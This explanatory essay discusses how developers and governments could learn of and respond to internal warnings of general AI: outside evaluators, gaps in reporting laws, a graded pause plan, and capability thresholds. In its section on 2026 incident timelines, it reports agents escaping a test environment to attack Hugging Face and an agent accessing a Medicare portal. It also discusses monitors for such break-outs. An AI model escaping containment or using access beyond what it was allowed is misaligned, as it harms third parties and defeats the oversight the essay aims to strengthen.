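An engineer whose managers dismissed a warning might want to tell someone who does not work for those managers. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. By the end of November Anthropic was working with such evaluators, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

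Under this arrangement, METR's review of Anthropic gave the public an outside estimate of the company's speed-up. But Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish, and METR could not require the company to act on the review's conclusion.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei has since proposed a law that would require independent safety tests and outside evaluators with "employee-like access," and would let the government block models that fail the tests. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly suggest that governments could require outsiders to evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or could station evaluators in the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear plants.

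Bodkin and colleagues propose a narrower power to stop work. Auditors would pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they did not understand it well enough, they would have to stop development that depended on it until they did. A team that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. This could halt research that AI had taken over from people, even if nobody agreed on whether the AI was generally intelligent. It would not catch a generally intelligent model that its developers understood as well as they understood other models.

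### Whether the law would require a report

Existing rules cover harm much better than they cover abilities that have not yet caused any. The table shows whether each rule would require a developer to report an internal AGI alarm.

| Rule | Would the developer have to report it? | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not as an incident, but perhaps in a summary of risks from internal use | The next summary, up to three months later |
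| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The same, once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Unclear, and largely for the developer to judge | No fixed date for an unreleased model |
| White House accord | No legal duty | None |
| US–China incident channel | No, since it connects governments | None |

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how these two state laws, the EU rules and a proposed federal act deal with AI that a company uses only internally. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only one of the four kinds of incident the law defines can occur before anybody is harmed, and it would not cover a well-behaved AGI. It requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test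 designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The same law requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that believed it had built AGI would probably have to say so in the summary, but only if it had assessed the AGI as a catastrophic risk. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives summaries, not the underlying test results, and has no independent way to check them. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word.

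California could pass such a summary to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. The state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the law, but SB 53 creates no procedure for stopping a training run.

New York's provisions on internal use are nearly identical. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and it makes large developers register with the state and renew their registration every two years. Officials would therefore know which companies to ask about an alarm, though not which models those companies were running.

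In Europe, the AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not extend to AI that helps develop commercial models. Nobody has tested these boundaries yet. The code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, comes closest to covering a warning of general intelligence. It calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gets access to more tools or uses more computation per task. A model could become generally intelligent in these ways without retraining.

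However, the developer judges whether a change is material. A model might gain a little ability from each of 20 small changes, and the developer could call every one immaterial. Detailed reports on a model's capabilities are also due only when the developer places the model on the market. For a system used only inside the company, European officials would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, along with reports of any serious incidents.

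The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights, but officials would need to know which developers to ask. The act's ban on deploying a system without complying would also not cover a system used only inside the company, so a developer could run an AGI internally for years before the ban applied.

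The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These could provide more channels for raising a warning inside a company, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could be enough to put the public at risk.

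The United States announced an AI incident channel with China four days before the accord. Washington could use it to pass on a warning, or to assure Beijing that a rumour was false, but only if the company had already told it. An AGI that had done no harm might not count as an incident. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that countries agree on when to share early-warning indicators as well as incidents, which would help fill this gap.

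They also find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI for AI research or don't specify what companies have to measure. They propose standard reports to governments and auditors on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving, how companies oversee it, and how they decide to use it more widely internally. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Under such a law, officials would have seen the figures on Claude's share of Anthropic's research even if Anthropic hadn't published them. But officials might not hear about an unexplained jump in a probe's readings unless the law required companies to report that too.

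### How long real warnings took in 2026

Two incidents show how slowly information can reach the people who need it, even after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

Reporting took longer in the second case. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. Some of that time may have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. The delay was 28 times New York's 72-hour limit, though that limit covers different incidents.

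| What had to happen | Case or rule | Time taken or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor notices a break-out | OpenAI, September | Within 15 minutes |
| A person starts to review the alert | The same | 3 minutes more |
| The developer links an attack to its own agents | Hugging Face, July | 7 days after the attack ended |
| The developer announces a suspected capability | Astra, August | The day after it reached that view |
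| The developer confirms the capability | The same | 25 days after the announcement |
| A government hears about access to its own system | Medicare portal | 84 days |
| The public hears about a riskier internal model | Anthropic's policy | Up to 30 days after a determination |
| A state hears about risks from internal use | SB 53 | Up to about 3 months |

OpenAI has improved its detection since July. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after the attack and knew what to look for, so the September case, which nobody had rehearsed, is better evidence of the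 system's speed.

The slower steps would use up most of the lead time that an AGI alarm might give. Suppose a precursor appears 16 days before onset, as it would in a 100-day training run if Howe's ratio held. If a developer reports every 91 days and the precursor is equally likely to appear on any day in that period, the chance that a report falls due before onset is 16/91, or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the government would learn of the warning only after onset. If automated research were running ten times as fast as research does today, those 91 days would allow about two and a half years of progress at the present pace.

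### A graded response

A developer could avoid some of these delays by deciding in advance how to respond to each level of evidence. The table shows one possible plan.

| Step | What sets it off | What happens | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | One unusual reading | Staff repeat the measurement and begin a different test | The evaluation team | 48 hours to explain the reading |
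| Restrict | No innocent explanation by then | Staff isolate the checkpoint and keep it out of research on its successors | The safety officer | The same day |
| Notify | The same | The company tells its board, its outside evaluators and a government office, in confidence | The safety officer | 72 hours from the first reading |
| Pause | The second test agrees | The company stops training that builds on the checkpoint | The chief executive, with a right of appeal to the board | A review after 30 days |

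Notification comes before the pause because it is much cheaper. Suppose a confidential report costs $50,000 in staff time, and early notice of a real onset could let a government prevent $10 million of harm. By the rule for responding to alarms, the report is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 0.5% chance of being true. A pause that costs $100 million and could prevent a net loss of $1 billion is worthwhile if that chance is more than 9%.

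The government office could probably cope with the number of reports. With daily checks and the error rates from the earlier example, six developers would each have about four alarms a year and send about 24 reports in total, nearly all of them false. If they reported an alarm only after a second independent test gave the same result, the office would receive about three reports a year, but each would arrive later. The main danger is a leak, because another country might react to a false report as though it were true.

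Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest useful preparations for the restriction and the pause. Governments, AI companies and data centre operators could work out beforehand how to pause particular research workloads without shutting down everything else. Companies could also run some tests on networks with no outside connection, which would limit the harm if the alarm were true.

The 30-day review allows slightly more time than OpenAI needed to confirm Astra's cyber capabilities. Confirming AGI would probably take longer, since OpenAI already had a written definition and ready-made tests for the cyber capabilities. Anthropic plans to try out a 14-day wait between finishing a frontier model and using it in research on future models, according to InfoCom. Two weeks would give staff time to look for warning signs, but it would not have been enough to confirm Astra's capabilities.

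### Reasons to hide or inflate a warning

The staff who run the tests may own shares in the company, and the executives who receive the results certainly care about its value. They could suppress a warning without lying, by asking for one more test, choosing the analysis that puts a result just below the threshold (1.9 instead of 2.1), or attributing an ability to a quirk of the test harness.

The first market reaction suggests that investors may not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 8% on the day it announced its training delay, less than two weeks after it joined the Nasdaq. But this is one day's trading in a volatile new share, and Amodei published his proposals for a law at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay. Investors might also have reacted less favourably to a delay with no end date than to one of six weeks.

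An employee who thinks managers are hiding a warning has some protection in California. SB 53 requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. But Kwon and Casper note that the law's protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a strange reading while working on training efficiency might not be covered. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

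Anthropic's own rules go further in some respects. Any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of its policy to any of several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for a few executives to misrepresent the evidence. But management doesn't breach the policy if it considers a warning and rejects it in good faith, so the reporting channel may not help an employee who still believes the warning.

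The opposite temptation, to exaggerate, is strongest when a warning is public. A laboratory might hint at AGI to attract investors or to win rules that hold back its competitors. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. A confidential report to a technical office would weaken both temptations. It would bring the laboratory no publicity, and the laboratory would have less reason to withhold it if it didn't automatically lead to a long pause.

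### Fixed triggers or discretion

People who write a trigger in advance don't yet know whose model it will stop, so they have less reason to write it in a particular company's favor. Everyone can also see afterwards whether the company kept to it. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* adds that the company shouldn't be the one to decide whether its model has crossed the threshold. Outside bodies test OpenAI's models for biological and cyber risks, but according to the post, none tests them for self-improvement, the category closest to an AGI alarm.

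A trigger that applied to every developer would also reduce the disadvantage of stopping first. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company's September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. They proposed shared capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. The main condition for passing the first threshold would be that people can still monitor the model.

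They want to base the thresholds largely on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is continuous and hard to dispute within one laboratory, but it depends on how the laboratory divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the natural logarithms of their token probabilities add up to −200 in each case. The perplexity is about 7.4 if the passage is divided into 100 tokens and about 5.0 if it is divided into 125.

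OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would also miss a system that became general because somebody gave it better tools. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI recommends using other evaluations alongside perplexity, which might cover some of these gaps.

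One rule in Amodei's proposal would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The law would have to define which models count as powerful, but nobody would need to detect AGI.

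The effect of such a wait would grow as research became faster. If each generation of models takes 180 days to build and the wait adds 60, the cycle becomes 240 days, a third longer than before. If automation cuts the work to 18 days, the cycle becomes 78 days, more than four times as long. In practice the wait would add less, because people and older models could continue the research. The wait would also delay every new model above the line, including the many that gave no cause for concern.

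The case for discretion rests largely on experience with fixed rules. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because predefined tests could miss new risks or stop a model that was far from dangerous, and because its best tests kept changing. It had also required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a trained model, and found that teams spent their time repeating evaluations instead of improving them. It substantially changed its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. If a law had fixed the wording in March, it would have bound developers to a definition that Anthropic abandoned within weeks.

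Some politicians think neither approach is enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Their ban wouldn't depend on a warning from inside a laboratory, though somebody would still have to decide which systems it covered. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

People disagree mostly about when to pause, and much less about whom to tell. A fixed trigger for a long pause could cost billions of dollars if the definition proved wrong, which is a strong reason to leave room for judgement. A mistaken confidential report would waste only a few days of staff time. Lawmakers could therefore make reporting mandatory now, with a deadline of days, and revise the list of test results that require a report as the tests improve.
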